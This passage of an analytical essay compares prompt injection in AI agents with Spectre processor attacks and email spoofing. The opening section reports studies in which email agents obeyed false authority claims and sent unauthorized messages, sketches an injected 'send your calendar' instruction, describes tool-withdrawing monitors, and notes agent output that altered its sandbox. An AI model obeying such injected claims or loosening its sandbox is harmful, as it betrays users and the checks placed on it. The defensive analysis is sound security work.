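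*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough to prevent these attacks. Suppose an email asks an agent to arrange a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The danger is that this claim may be false, even though the email contains no hidden command. An agent that ignores all such claims is safe from this trick but will also ignore real approvals.

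The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker has invented it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both. It pays the attacker with probability p and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to 1, so making the agent more cautious reduces payments to attackers only by increasing refusals of honest requests.

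Their experiments suggest that current agents handle false claims badly. In one, an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no authorization from users to send anything. It sent a message in 0.67% of cases when ordinary emails claimed authority, but in 96.7% after a second copy of the same model had repeatedly revised the emails. Extra training against injections can make the problem worse. In another test, a version of Meta's Llama with such training sent unauthorized replies to 88% of emails that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the original model.

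Whether this theorem applies depends on what the agent can check. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved that there are always situations the agent cannot tell apart. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, it can distinguish the two situations. Companies use similar checks to protect human clerks from the same fraud. So this part of the problem is not unique to language models, and it would remain even if someone invented a model that never confused data with instructions.

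### A guarantee outside the model

Researchers can prove that an agent is secure in a limited sense without making its model harder to fool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) assumes that the model may obey anything an attacker writes, and that a separate program, the monitor, allows or denies each use of a tool. It compares the agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't learn anything from it that the hypothetical version would not also reveal. Dongol borrowed this definition from research on speculative execution, the processor feature that Spectre exploits.

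For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects the instruction "send your calendar" learns only what they could have learned by asking for a meeting, so this does not count as a leak. If the agent also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, that does count as a leak, because the twin would never send it.

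Dongol proved that an agent is relatively secure if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Suppose Alice's agent looks up her account number and then opens an attacker's email, which tells it to visit a web address containing the number. The monitor has already taken away the agent's ability to visit web addresses, so the instruction fails. If the monitor acts even slightly later, the attacker could get the number out.

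Whether a limit works depends on details like this. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice has to approve each reply before it goes out. If her approval lets the agent send any one message, an injected instruction can make it send her private data instead. If she approves the exact text, the injection can't change what goes out, but an attacker who can time the agent's replies may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

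The proof, which Dongol checked by computer, applies under strict conditions. Each injection may trigger only one tool call, and the moment when the model obeys can't depend on secret data or on the monitor's responses. The proof covers leaks but not sabotage, such as deleting files. It excludes tools whose answers depend on what the agent asks, such as search engines. It also excludes agents whose model chooses every step as it goes, which rules out much of what people want from a general-purpose agent.

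Such restrictions also make an agent less useful. An agent that loses the ability to send messages when it opens an email can't reply to that email. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied every request would be secure by his definition, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job.

Real systems can also fail to enforce their stated limits. According to Poireault, Ariel Fogel of OWASP said that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier because they already included the commands the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox meant to contain the agent. Dongol's proof assumes that the agent can't alter the monitor.

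### What follows from each kind of claim

A theorem justifies giving up on a perfect defence only where its assumptions hold. Cohen's proof is a good reason to distrust anyone who sells a perfect virus scanner, but it gives no estimate of how many viruses a good scanner will miss, and it is not a reason to stop using computers. Similarly, a company can dismiss any filter that supposedly stops every false claim an agent can't check, but it can't conclude from this that agents are too dangerous to use. A defence that is adequate for sorting CVs may be far too weak for approving payments, and no theorem about language models determines how strong a defence each task needs.

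An argument that a flaw is unfixable because of a system's design applies only to systems with that design. Pant and colleagues list three kinds of system that their theorem doesn't cover. One processes trusted and untrusted text in separate parts of the model, another blocks untrusted text from influencing certain computations, and the third leaves decisions about tools to software outside the model. When a vendor offers a new design, a buyer should therefore ask whether the design enforces a limit on what untrusted text can affect, or whether the model is only trained to respect one.

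Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack in which data spills into memory where the computer treats it as code. The Anderson report described such attacks in 1972. Because computers keep code and data in the same memory, this flaw, like prompt injection, seemed to follow from how the system works. Engineers contained the problem over about three decades with several measures that each stopped some attacks. From 2003, for example, some processors could refuse to run code from memory set aside for data. Newer programming languages prevent this kind of mistake altogether.

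The comparison gives some reason for hope, but language models may be harder to repair. Preventing a processor from running data as code removes little useful function, but a language model has to let data influence what it does. For example, an agent that reads a customer's complaint must respond to its contents. A new design would have to allow that influence while preventing the text from changing the agent's goals or permissions, and nobody has shown that a general-purpose agent can do both reliably.

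A company that waits for such a design should also expect adoption to take time after the design appears. SQL injection caused a decade of break-ins even though websites could prevent it with parameterized queries. Replacing the old kind of model in every product that uses it would be much harder than adding those queries to a website.

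## Do partial fixes hold? Processors and Spectre

A company that doesn't want to wait for a new design can rely on partial fixes, and processors show how well those hold. Researchers disclosed the Spectre attacks in January 2018. Manufacturers kept speculative execution, the feature the attacks exploit, and added protections around it. For almost nine years, researchers have been breaking those protections and engineers have been replacing them.

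### How a discarded guess leaks a secret

A processor may have to wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor saves its current state, guesses which path the program will take and starts work on it. This saves time when the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor restores the saved state and takes the other path, so the program's results are the same as if it had waited.

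But the processor doesn't restore everything. Data it fetched on the wrong path stays in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen compare this to a hiker who takes the wrong trail and turns back, leaving footprints in the mud.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed how an attacker can read the traces left by a processor's wrong guesses. Suppose a program looks up items in a list of ten, after checking that the item number a visitor supplies is no higher than ten. The attacker requests valid items many times, so the processor begins to predict that the check will pass. Then the attacker requests item 5,000, which is far beyond the end of the list, in a part of the program's memory that happens to hold a password. While the processor waits for the length of the list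 to arrive, it predicts that the check will pass and reads a character of the password.

The program's next step uses the character it has just read to pick an entry from a second list. If the character is S, which computers store as the number 83, the processor loads entry 83 into the cache. The check then fails and the processor discards its work, but entry 83 stays in the cache. The attacker times how long each entry in the second list takes to read. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the character was an S. By repeating this for each character, the attacker recovers the whole password.

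Few programs contain exactly these steps, but Kocher and colleagues found usable sequences in ordinary software. They also wrote a web page script that created its own sequence and read the memory of the browser running it. Their attacks worked on Intel and AMD chips and on Samsung and Qualcomm phone chips.

Researchers disclosed a related attack, Meltdown, at the same time. An ordinary program is not allowed to read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some Intel processors checked this permission too late, so speculative work continued with the forbidden data long enough to leave a trace in the cache. Intel removed this flaw in later processors by making them check sooner. On older chips, operating systems kept the kernel's memory out of ordinary programs' reach.

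Spectre works even when the processor checks permissions on time. In the password example, the program reads its own memory, which the chip always allows. Only the program's rule about the length of the list forbids the read, and the processor performs the read before it has applied that rule. Kocher and colleagues called some of the available countermeasures "makeshift" and thought a sound solution would need new processor designs.

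### What experts declared unfixable

CERT, an American centre that publishes security advisories, at first wrote in its notice, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware," according to Softpedia's *Security org provides awkward advice in CPU bug saga* (2018). Within days CERT removed the sentence. It told VentureBeat (2018) that it was not currently recommending replacement, and that owners should install operating system updates when they became available.

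The first notice described what would remove the flaw, and the second described what an owner could do that week. Replacing the processor was hardly an option, because all the major manufacturers had affected products and a new processor would probably have had the same flaw. Canada's government still listed replacement as a last resort for organizations whose mitigations failed.

A year later, Google engineers who had spent that year trying to protect the Chrome browser made a more careful declaration. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) reported that they knew of no comprehensive software remedy on existing hardware. The name Spectre comes from speculative execution, but they also thought it fitting because the flaw "seems destined to haunt us for a long time".

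Mcilroy and colleagues start from the difference between the simple processor programmers imagine, which carries out one instruction after another, and the one they use. A real chip produces the same results, but it uses caches and predictors that are meant to be invisible to programs. These hidden parts exist to make some operations faster than others, so a program that can measure time can extract some information about their contents. Making the clock less precise doesn't help for long. The researchers proved, in a mathematical model, that a program can amplify a tiny timing difference until even a coarse clock can measure it.

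They then built working attacks in three programming languages. By combining these techniques, an attacker can write a routine that reads any data in its own process, the memory that an operating system gives to a running program. For decades, software makers had kept data secret by relying on programming language rules that stop one part of a program from reading another part's data, but those rules could no longer keep data secret on existing processors.

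The claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Mcilroy and colleagues studied only attacks within a single process. They wrote about the hardware of the time and described protection in future chips as an open problem. They also did not prove that a remedy was impossible, since "no known remedy" was based on what a skilled team had tried.

### The first repairs and their price

Hardly anyone stopped using fast processors because of Spectre. Intel's sales grew that year, and cloud companies kept renting out computers. In the first week of January, Amazon had nearly all of its cloud service protected, and Intel expected to have updates for about 90% of its recent processors by the end of the following week, according to CIO Dive. The hurry caused problems, and Intel soon had to ask customers to stop installing its first updates because some computers were restarting unexpectedly, as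 WeLiveSecurity (2018) reported.

Software makers could add instructions, called barriers, that stop the processor from running ahead at dangerous points. Mcilroy and colleagues measured the slowdown in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs web pages' programs, using a set of test programs called Octane. Putting a barrier at every branch slowed the tests by a factor of 2.8. Retpoline, which protects jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs, slowed them by a factor of 1.52.

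Narrower protections slowed programs less. One, which forces any out-of-range item number to zero even when the processor guesses wrong, slowed them by 10%. A broader version, which spoils the address of any data the program tries to load after a wrong guess, slowed them by 19%. None of these stopped every attack. The team wrote that nothing it could think of worked against one variant, in which the processor reads an old value before a newer one has replaced it.

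The repairs were also easy to undo by accident. A Chrome engineer added an unrelated speed improvement that deleted some of the Spectre protections because they looked like unnecessary work.

Cloud companies had a further problem because many processor cores run two programs at once. On Intel chips the two programs shared a predictor, so one could influence the predictor's guesses about the other. Providers therefore began to control which customers share a core. For example, Microsoft's Windows Server 2019 by default never runs two customers' virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud companies rent out) on one core at once.

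### Chrome puts each site in its own process

Google's Chrome team eventually stopped trying to prevent the leak inside a process. A web page can include a frame from another website, and Chrome used to run both in one process. An attacker's page could load a frame from a site where the user was logged in, bringing private data into the same process as the attacker's code. With Site Isolation, which Google launched on desktop computers in July 2018, Chrome gives each website its own process. The attacker's page can still use Spectre to read everything in its process, but that process now contains little data from other websites.

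Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) report in *Site Isolation* that the defense increased Chrome's memory use by 9% to 13%. They had expected a larger increase because the number of processes rose by about half, but each process was smaller and closed sooner. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to show their first content. Going back to an earlier page slowed down more, by 28% in the faster cases (from 177 to 227 milliseconds).

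After turning on Site Isolation, Chrome removed the earlier protections from its JavaScript engine and restored web pages' access to precise clocks. The team had never liked those restrictions, which had disrupted web applications such as AutoCAD. These changes recovered some of the lost speed and showed that the team trusted Site Isolation more than the earlier protections.

Google could move this quickly because it had started work on Site Isolation before anyone knew about Spectre, as protection against ordinary browser bugs. The design took almost 450,000 lines of code. A company that started only in January 2018 would have needed the partial repairs for much longer. Mozilla later built a similar design for Firefox. gHacks' *Firefox's Project Fission* describes it as a "mammoth project" that needed work from nearly every Firefox engineering team.

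Site Isolation has gaps. Web pages may include images and scripts from other sites, so these still enter the attacker's process. Different parts of one website can also share a process, and researchers exploited this in 2021 with an attack called Spook.js. On Android phones, where memory is scarcer, Google at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords, according to the Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

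### Cloudflare keeps its customers together

The internet company Cloudflare faced the same problem and chose the opposite solution. Its Workers service runs small programs for other companies on servers near their users. Tens of thousands of customers can share one process, because with separate processes, programs would start more slowly and each server could handle fewer customers. Any customer could therefore try to use Spectre to read another's data.

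Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledged that no complete defence was known, and aimed to make attacks too difficult to be feasible. Cloudflare stopped the clock while a customer's program was computing, prohibited several ways to build a substitute clock, and watched for programs that behaved like a Spectre attack. It moved suspicious programs into their own processes.

Detection had its own trade-offs. One early detector looked for repeated wrong guesses by the processor. It wrongly flagged 2.83% of harmless programs, and moving them raised the system's overhead by 50%, according to InfoQ (2021). Another detector, which looked for heavy processor use, wrongly flagged only 0.61% and raised overhead by 2%.

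The best attack known in 2021 leaked 120 bits an hour, so stealing a 256-bit encryption key would have taken about two hours. In 2024 and early 2025, researchers from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh attacked the live service again, using only programs they controlled. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that they leaked 12 bits a second with 99% accuracy, a rate at which stealing the same key would take 21 seconds.

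The attack got around each protection separately. Cloudflare had stopped the local clock, so the attacking program got the time from another computer and amplified the signal until it was detectable despite network delays. Cloudflare also limited how long a program could run, but a feature for long-lived connections kept resetting the limit, so a program could run for more than 20 hours. The detector moved a suspicious program only after it had finished, by which time the secret had leaked. It also measured the processor's wrong guesses relative to other activity, so the constant requests for the time made the attack look like a program busy with network traffic.

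An attacker could easily share a process with a victim, because Cloudflare's system usually started the victim's program in the attacker's process when the attacker's program called it.

Cloudflare improved its detector and, since September 2025, has also used a processor feature that locks each customer's memory with a separate key, so the chip blocks one customer's code from directly reading another's memory. The customers still share a process, which keeps the service fast. Schwarzl and Pedersen warn that the feature does not stop Spectre completely, partly because the processor has a limited number of keys.

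Cloudflare's experience can support either side of the argument over partial fixes. Its 2021 defences were far weaker than it had thought. But it found no sign that anyone had attacked its customers this way in the previous three years, and during that time it avoided the slowdown and expense of stricter isolation. It also discovered the weakness itself, by paying people to attack its system.

### Repairs between programs and the kernel

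Chrome's solution assumes that the operating system and the processor keep processes apart. Keeping that assumption true has taken constant work, mostly because of a version of the attack called Spectre v2. In this version, the attacker trains the processor to predict that another program, often the kernel, will jump to code that leaks data.

Retpoline, an early defense against Spectre, replaces jumps with returns, the instructions that end a subroutine, because the processor predicts returns by a different mechanism. In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan trace what happened to this and later protections.

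| Year | Attack | What it got around | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Retbleed | Retpoline, on Intel and AMD chips | New safeguards for returns |
| 2022 | Branch History Injection | Intel hardware that separates the kernel's predictions from other programs' | No loading of small programs into the kernel by ordinary users |
| 2023 | Inception | AMD's 2022 safeguard for returns | A safe prediction planted just before each return |
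| 2024 | InSpectre Gadget | The 2022 restriction on loading programs | Clearing or separating the record of recent jumps when the kernel takes over |
| 2025 | Training Solo | The 2024 protection | New microcode, kernel patches and a new processor instruction |
| 2025 | Branch Privilege Injection | Intel's hardware separation again | New microcode |
| 2026 | Interrupt Injection | AMD's 2023 protection and Intel's 2024 one | A kernel patch planned by AMD, nothing further required by Intel |

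Some repairs slowed processors much more than others. Retbleed's discoverers measured slowdowns of between 14% and 39% from the patches. The fix for Branch Privilege Injection, a change to microcode (the updatable software inside a processor), slowed one generation of Intel chips by at most 2.7% in tests.

Most of these repairs blocked the route that the previous attack had used. Training Solo shows the limits of this approach. Earlier attackers trained the predictor from their own program, so engineers separated each program's predictions from the kernel's. In Training Solo the attacker gets the kernel to train itself, and VUSec's *Training Solo* reports that this defeats even perfect separation. (VUSec is a security research group in Amsterdam.)

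Interrupt Injection exploits the interval between clearing the predictor and the kernel's next jump. Protections work only if nobody can train the predictor again in that interval. It may last only a few instructions, but an ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel at almost any moment. On AMD's Zen 2 chips, with the latest protections on, Trujillo and Yan read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second. In five of ten attempts, they found the file that stores scrambled passwords within 18 minutes. On Intel chips, they caused wrong guesses in the kernel but did not build a full attack. Intel replied that practical exploitation "depends on many factors", so it has in effect accepted this risk.

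Some repairs had bugs. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (2024) describes an instruction on some Intel processors that should erase all predictions of this kind. Faulty microcode left a few in place, and the researcher used them to attack another process.

There was also a gap in cloud hosting, where virtual machines are supposed to keep customers away from the host computer that runs them. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich used an attack called VMScape to show that processors did not fully separate their predictions for a virtual machine from those for its host. The attack affected every generation of AMD's Zen chips and some older Intel ones, according to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, and on a Zen 4 chip it read the host's memory at 32 bytes a second.

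New attacks were still appearing in September 2026, when VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which affects Intel, AMD and Arm chips (Kovacs, 2026, *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). The attack targets software that writes new machine code while it runs, as browsers and the Linux kernel do. On Linux, it can obtain the administrator's scrambled password in minutes (Underhill, 2026, *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes*). A Linux fix from July seems to address the same weakness. *CVE-2026-64508* (Lutra Security, 2026) explains that when the kernel put new code where old code had been, the processor could still apply a prediction left over from the old code. The kernel now erases predictions before it reuses the space.

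SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that three commercial chip designs based on RISC-V, a newer open processor standard that many companies now use, are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. The software protections for older chips can't simply be carried over, so RISC-V makers lack the eight years of repairs made for those chips. Their engineers knew about Spectre and still built chips that guess ahead, presumably because slower chips would not have sold.

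### Why are there no known victims?

No one has publicly confirmed a real attack that stole data with Spectre. In January 2018 the Canadian Cyber Incident Response Centre knew of no confirmed exploitation, and Cloudflare searched for it and found none. The closest case came in 2021, when the security researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre attack programs uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. They appeared to come from a commercial security-testing kit rather than a criminal campaign.

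The mitigations can't fully explain the lack of known attacks. They probably did discourage the most worrying kind, in which a web page reads every visitor's data from other sites. Browser makers acted early, and Site Isolation then removed most of what such a page could steal. But many computers went without updates in 2018, and fully updated ones were open to Retbleed until 2022 and to Inception until 2023, yet no attacks on them came to light. If the mitigations were all that held attackers back, some of these gaps should have produced victims.

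Attackers may also have easier methods. Spectre only lets an attacker read data, and the attacker must first run a program on the victim's computer, adapt it to the exact processor and software, and know where to look. At VMScape's 32 bytes a second, copying one gigabyte of memory would take about a year. A criminal who wants a password can usually get it faster with a fraudulent email. This would explain why even unprotected computers seem to have escaped Spectre attacks. The explanation is less convincing for cloud hosting, where an attacker can legally rent space on the same machine as a valuable target and a single stolen key may be worth weeks of work.

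Attacks may also be happening unnoticed. According to the Canadian alert, exploitation leaves no traces and victims are unlikely to detect it. Cloudflare's detector, built to catch such attacks, missed the one by the company's own researchers. Widespread criminal use would still be hard to hide, because security companies collect millions of malicious programs and would probably have found Spectre code in some of them. But a few careful attacks by an intelligence agency could easily have gone unseen.

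Easier alternatives are therefore the best explanation for the lack of ordinary crime using Spectre, with some help from the mitigations. There is almost no evidence about whether spies have used it. Laboratory attacks kept defeating the partial fixes, so the low losses show only that a broken fix may do little harm while attackers have easier methods. That could change if those methods become harder or if someone makes Spectre attacks easy to adapt.

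### Why some boundaries could move

Site Isolation has lasted better than the repairs it replaced because Chrome's engineers only had to decide which data a page's process should contain. They no longer needed to predict how a malicious page would exploit the processor.

They could do this because the web already had a suitable dividing line: every page comes from a site, and most private data belongs to one site. The kernel has no equivalent. It has to work with every program's data, so its engineers can't put all of that data out of its reach, and they keep repairing the predictor instead. Reis and colleagues accept that Chrome depends on those repairs, since a page that could read the kernel's memory would get around Site Isolation. The change left the companies that make processors and operating systems to maintain the boundary, and they can at least fix it for all programs at once.

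Some researchers now want to apply the same reasoning inside the kernel. Trujillo, Kotra and colleagues, a team from MIT and AMD, describe existing protections against Spectre v2 as "often ad-hoc" and too closely tied to particular attacks. They point out that every such attack has to reach a secret after the processor guesses wrong. They propose two protections that would make secrets harder to reach without preventing the wrong guesses.

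## Who bears the loss, and who can compel a repair? Email spoofing

Google could put each website in its own process because it controlled Chrome, but nobody controls email. Separately run servers all over the world exchange messages under shared rules that allow spoofing, which means sending a message under a false identity. The organization whose name the forger uses is usually best placed to prevent the forgery, but whoever believes the message bears the loss. Engineers had partial remedies for about twenty years, and most organizations had little reason to apply them.

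### Why anyone can use anyone's address

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) set out the procedure, known as SMTP, that mail servers still use. Suppose an attacker wants Pat, who pays the bills at a building firm called Mercer, to believe a message comes from a supplier, Harlow Timber. The attacker's computer connects to Mercer's mail server. It gives accounts@harlow.example as the sender, then Pat's address as the recipient, and the server replies "OK" to each. The computer then sends a message asking Pat to pay future invoices into a new bank account, and ends it with a line containing only a full stop. The server accepts the message and puts it in Pat's mailbox.

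No step in this exchange checks whether the computer belongs to Harlow. In Postel's example, a user called Smith writes to three people on another machine, which refuses the copy for Green because Green has no mailbox there. A server can check whether a recipient is one of its own users, but it has no list of users on other machines with which to check a sender.

The message also carries a sender's address in two places. Servers report delivery problems to the envelope address, which is given at the start of the exchange. Pat sees the address in the "From" line, which is part of the message itself and is "just text the sender types", according to Portland State University's *Email Security*. The two don't have to match, and they may differ for honest reasons, such as when an assistant writes on a manager's behalf or a company wants error reports to go to a separate address.

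Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, the current SMTP standard, calls SMTP mail "inherently insecure" because even fairly casual users can create messages that fool a naive recipient, but considers it "largely misguided" to stop people entering addresses other than their own, since that would also block honest uses. The standard instead recommends that people digitally sign their own messages, which doesn't depend on the servers in between, but few people ever adopted this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has approved a revision of the standard, but it was still awaiting publication in May 2026, according to the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*.

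### Three checks on one forged invoice

Engineers kept SMTP and added three checks to it. All three use the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory where the owner of a domain, such as harlow.example, can publish technical information.

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), Harlow publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. Mercer's server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address, finds that the attacker's machine isn't on it, and can refuse the message. But the attacker can register a domain, publish an SPF list for it, and use that domain in the envelope address while still writing Harlow's address in the "From" line. The message then passes SPF and looks the same to Pat as before.

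With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), Harlow's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and Mercer's server checks the signature with a public key from Harlow's DNS records. A valid signature shows that Harlow's server signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The attacker can't produce Harlow's signature but can send the message unsigned or sign it with another domain's key.

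Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) connects these checks to the address that Pat sees. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line (Herr and Levine, 2026). Harlow publishes a policy for messages that fail. "None" means Harlow has no preference, "quarantine" means it considers them suspicious, and "reject" means it considers them an invalid use of its name. Harlow can also ask for reports on mail sent in its name, which help it find forgeries and its own mistakes.

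The table shows how the checks treat six messages. The SPF and DKIM columns show whether a message passes for at least one domain, and the DMARC column shows whether it passes for the domain Pat sees.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow's real invoice, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forgery with Harlow's address in both places | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery with the attacker's domain on the envelope | Pass | Pass | Fail |
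| Harlow's real invoice, forwarded automatically | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Real message from Harlow through a mailing list that adds a footer | Depends on the list | Fail | Fail |
| Forgery from a lookalike domain | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The problems arise in the last two rows. A mailing list resends each message to its subscribers from its own machine, and many lists add a footer, which breaks the signature. A server that enforces DMARC strictly will therefore refuse some genuine mail. Ordinary forwarding causes fewer problems because the signature usually survives it, so Herr and Levine insist that a domain with a "reject" policy sign its mail rather than rely on SPF alone.

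A lookalike domain, such as harlow-timber.example, passes all three checks because the attacker owns it and can set them up correctly. The attacker can also send from any address with "Harlow Timber Accounts" as the display name, which appears beside the address. Many phone apps show only that name. DMARC covers neither trick. It also verifies the domain rather than the person, so email from a thief who has broken into Harlow's real mailbox passes too.

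### Protection that mostly helps other people

Harlow's records mainly protect Mercer. Somebody at Harlow has to find and list every machine and outside service that sends mail in the company's name, set up signatures, and deal with complaints when genuine messages go missing. In return, Harlow gets a somewhat safer reputation.

Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked the administrators of 4,000 popular domains why so few had adopted these protocols, and nine answered. A university administrator was "not motivated to set up SPF" but wanted people who emailed the university's users to set it up. Another thought setting up the protocols wasn't worth the trouble until more organizations had done it. Two pointed out that domains faced no penalty for publishing no anti-spoofing records.

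The administrators' own systems fit this pattern. Of the eight that Hu and colleagues could examine, seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for others to check. Nine volunteers are a small sample, but their account helps explain the results of much larger surveys. In 2015, about 40% of the million most popular domains had an SPF record and about 1% had DMARC. By January 2018, the shares had risen only to 44.9% and 5.1%. Among the thousand most popular domains, which include the banks and social networks that forgers most like to imitate, 73% had SPF and 41% had DMARC.

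Receivers couldn't force a repair either, because an ordinary company couldn't realistically refuse all unauthenticated mail. As long as receivers accepted it, senders had no reason to start authenticating their mail.

An agreed standard might have broken the deadlock early. In 2004 the IETF set up a working group to choose one way of checking senders, and the group tried to merge SPF with a proposal from Microsoft. Microsoft had applied for patents on part of the design, and open-source organizations, including the Apache Software Foundation, rejected its licence terms. The IETF closed the group that September without a standard. SPF reached the standards track only in 2014. DMARC followed on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), two years after the largest mail providers began requiring it.

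### What 35 providers did with forged mail

*End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) reports a test of how well the checks worked in practice. Between December 2017 and January 2018, Hu and Wang opened accounts with 35 popular email services and sent each one 1,500 forged messages, 52,500 in all. The messages used the names of 30 real domains, of which ten had published no records, ten had SPF or DKIM with a relaxed policy, and ten had a strict one. Hu and Wang varied the messages' content and the type of internet address they came from, and sent each service only one message every ten minutes.

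At least one forgery reached the inbox at 34 of the 35 services. The exception was Hotmail, which still delivered a forgery, with a warning, when it appeared to come from one of the user's contacts. Across all the services, 60.5% of forgeries reached the inbox when the imitated domain had no records, 47.3% when it had a relaxed policy and 28.4% when it had a strict one.

The protection worked well only when both the sending domain and the receiving service did their part, which these averages obscure. The table gives the share of forgeries that reached the inbox at six of the services.

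| Service | No records | Relaxed policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 93% | 66% | 0% |
| Yahoo | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| iCloud | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Hotmail | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fastmail | 70% | 65% | 64% |
| Juno | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Gmail ran all three checks, but they barely protected domains that had published no records. Fastmail also ran all three and still delivered most forgeries of strictly protected domains. Juno ran SPF and DKIM but still delivered everything. Hu and Wang concluded that providers tended to put delivery ahead of security. Users complain to their provider when a real message fails to arrive, but few victims of a forgery would think to blame the provider.

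Only nine of the services ever warned users about a forgery. In a separate test with 488 people, 48.9% of those who opened a forged message without a warning clicked on its link, compared with 37.2% of those who opened one with a warning. When the forger imitated one of the user's contacts, most services (25) automatically added something reassuring to the message, such as the contact's photograph or earlier emails.

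The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary fraud got through in 2018, because most of its messages were harmless and gave spam filters little to catch. It is a fair test of what a careful attacker could do by writing one plausible message to one person. Shen, Wang and colleagues later found more ways to spoof senders, described in *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (2021). They reported these to the providers, and 11 providers, including Gmail, Yahoo and iCloud, responded positively. Nobody seems to have repeated Hu and Wang's full test since the large providers tightened their rules, so the table may no longer describe any of these services.

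### Who could make senders act

A government can order its own departments to adopt a fix. In 2017 Hu and colleagues forged a message from the US immigration service and sent it to their own Yahoo account, where it reached the inbox without any warning. That October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a DMARC record within 90 days and to move to a "reject" policy within a year. The order required those agencies to protect the public whether or not they benefited, but it didn't apply to anyone else. In January 2018 only 0.6% of the million most popular domains had a DMARC policy of "reject".

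The large mail providers had a different kind of power because they could cut a sender off from so many users. A retailer that can't reach Gmail users loses a large part of its audience, so it will quickly find someone to fix its DNS records. Klensin had noted that any server may refuse mail for any reason that makes sense to its operator, but for a long time no operator was large enough to change how others behaved by doing so.

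In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. On 3 October 2023 Google and Yahoo jointly announced stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to their users. From February 2024 these senders had to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let people unsubscribe with one click, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%, according to AutoSPF, which sells SPF tools. MediaPost's *Gmail Draws The Line, Adds Tough Anti-Spam Rules* quotes a Yahoo director as saying that making email safe "takes all of us working together". Because the two companies acted together, neither had to fear losing users to the other over missing newsletters.

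Senders responded within weeks. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. It also cites Google's figures for the year, which show that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, and that there were 265 billion fewer of them. If both figures describe the same change, Gmail users still received roughly 140 billion such messages that year.

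Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025 for bulk mail to its consumer addresses, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail. Google was lenient at first and stepped up enforcement only in November 2025, with temporary and permanent rejections for senders who still didn't comply, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Even a mail provider as large as Google took about two years to go from announcing its rules to enforcing them fully.

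A fall in unauthenticated mail doesn't show an equal fall in forged mail, because much of the drop must come from honest senders setting up their records for the first time. Spammers can also authenticate their own domains. Authentication still helps a provider, because once it knows which domain a message really comes from, it can judge that domain by its past behaviour.

The rules also don't do enough to protect a company's name, because they accept a DMARC policy of "none", which asks receivers to do nothing about forgeries. Many senders did only that much. Valimail (2026) reports that awareness of DMARC is at 78% but enforcement is at only 42% and has stopped growing. Enforcement here means a policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Some companies may mistakenly think their mail provider has set a policy for them. A company using Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace still has to publish one for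 its own domain, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The large receivers made senders identify themselves because they needed this for their own filtering, but they have not made senders protect everybody else from forgeries.

### How much fraud depends on spoofing

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or a manager to get a company to send them money. Americans reported $3 billion in losses from it in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Only investment fraud cost more. Business email compromise made up about a seventh of all reported losses, which came to $20.877 billion (SecurityWeek, 2026).

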